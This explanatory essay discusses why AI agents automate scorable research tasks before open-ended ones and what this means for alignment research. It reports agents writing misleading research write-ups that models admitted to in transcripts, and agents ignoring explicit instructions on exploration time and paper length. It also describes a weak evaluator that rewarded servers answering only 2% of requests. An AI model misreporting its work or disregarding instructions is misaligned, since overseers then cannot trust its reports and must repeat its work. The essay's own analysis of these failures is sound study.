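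Three reasonable explanations could reconcile the two, though all were made after the fact. Monitoring may be the much easier task, for people as well as for AI. It may also be easier to check than it sounds, because a training failure usually becomes obvious soon afterwards, so warnings can be compared with the logs of past runs. And a speed test covers only part of what makes serving code acceptable. The code also has to fit into a large system that other people maintain, and one of the serving evaluators described earlier gave high scores to servers that answered 2% of requests.

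Measures of activity are less informative than success rates. OpenAI's agents now run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher works. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days' work for each human one. But *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time, which could rise without producing more discoveries.

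### Could something else explain the order?

Before most of this evidence existed, researchers expected engineering to be automated first. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), participants rated engineering tasks as easier to automate than generating ideas, citing problems with reasoning, novelty and reliability. Someone can therefore predict roughly the right order without mentioning evaluators, so a correct prediction doesn't show that evaluators cause that order.

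Training data is the most plausible rival explanation. The internet has a lot of code, much of it with tests, and plenty of charts. It has far fewer records of how researchers decided to abandon an approach, because published papers mostly describe what worked. This would explain why agents make acceptable charts without an exact score but are bad at backtracking. The two explanations overlap, because a good evaluator can also produce training data by sorting a model's own attempts.

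Commercial value probably matters too, because AI companies train hardest on the skills that customers pay for. But agents still do badly at making serving code faster in OpenAI's estimates, even though this would save an AI company money on every request. Needing only text may make AI research easier to automate than laboratory biology, but it can't explain which parts of AI research are automated first, because kernels, training recipes and research questions are all text or code.

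Task length is harder to dismiss as an explanation. OpenAI's agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and tasks that can be scored quickly tend to have short steps. An agent that loses track of its plan after several hours will fail at a six-day project even if every part of it can be scored. The agents in the shadow evaluations ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be, although a program could have checked both.

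Agents might also seem to master scored tasks first partly because researchers can't tell when they have mastered the others. It is easy to prove that an agent has made training 11% faster, but hard to prove that it has chosen a good research question. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Much of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

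A fairer test would pair tasks that take humans the same amount of time, rate their evaluators in advance, and record when agents reach a professional standard on each. An even better test would build an evaluator for a task that lacks one and check whether agents then improve faster on it than on similar tasks. The closest thing to this so far is the AI review in the shadow evaluations, which was too weak a score to settle the question.

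On present evidence, evaluators are useful for predicting which AI research tasks will be automated first and which last. Agents have beaten people at several tasks that can be scored in minutes, and they have not yet produced good answers to open research questions. Evaluators are much less useful for predicting the order of tasks between these extremes. They don't explain why agents are so much better at watching a training run than at writing serving code, or at a simple chart than at a complicated one.

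### Research on AI safety

OpenAI gives safety as one reason to automate research, arguing that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI agents. It adds that this doesn't justify pursuing rapid self-improvement, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

Much safety research has no exact score, so if evaluators determine which research is automated first, agents could speed up model training well before they could help much with a question like whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. The delay could be short if agents' skill at tasks with exact scores carries over to research without them.

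Some alignment problems have scores, such as training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Researchers can measure success because they know the right answers and hide them from both models. The experiment stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and nobody would know the right answers. A method could score well in the experiment and still fail in that future, so researchers who search for higher-scoring methods need other evidence that the experiment resembles the real problem.

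Checking the agents' work is a more immediate problem. Owen and Bye conclude that misleading write-ups make AI less useful for research, because a person has to check every result. In InnovationEval, they could compare each method with a known baseline and a known success, and they had transcripts in which the models admitted what they were doing. A safety researcher who asks an agent an open question would have no such comparison, and might have to repeat much of the work to check the answer.
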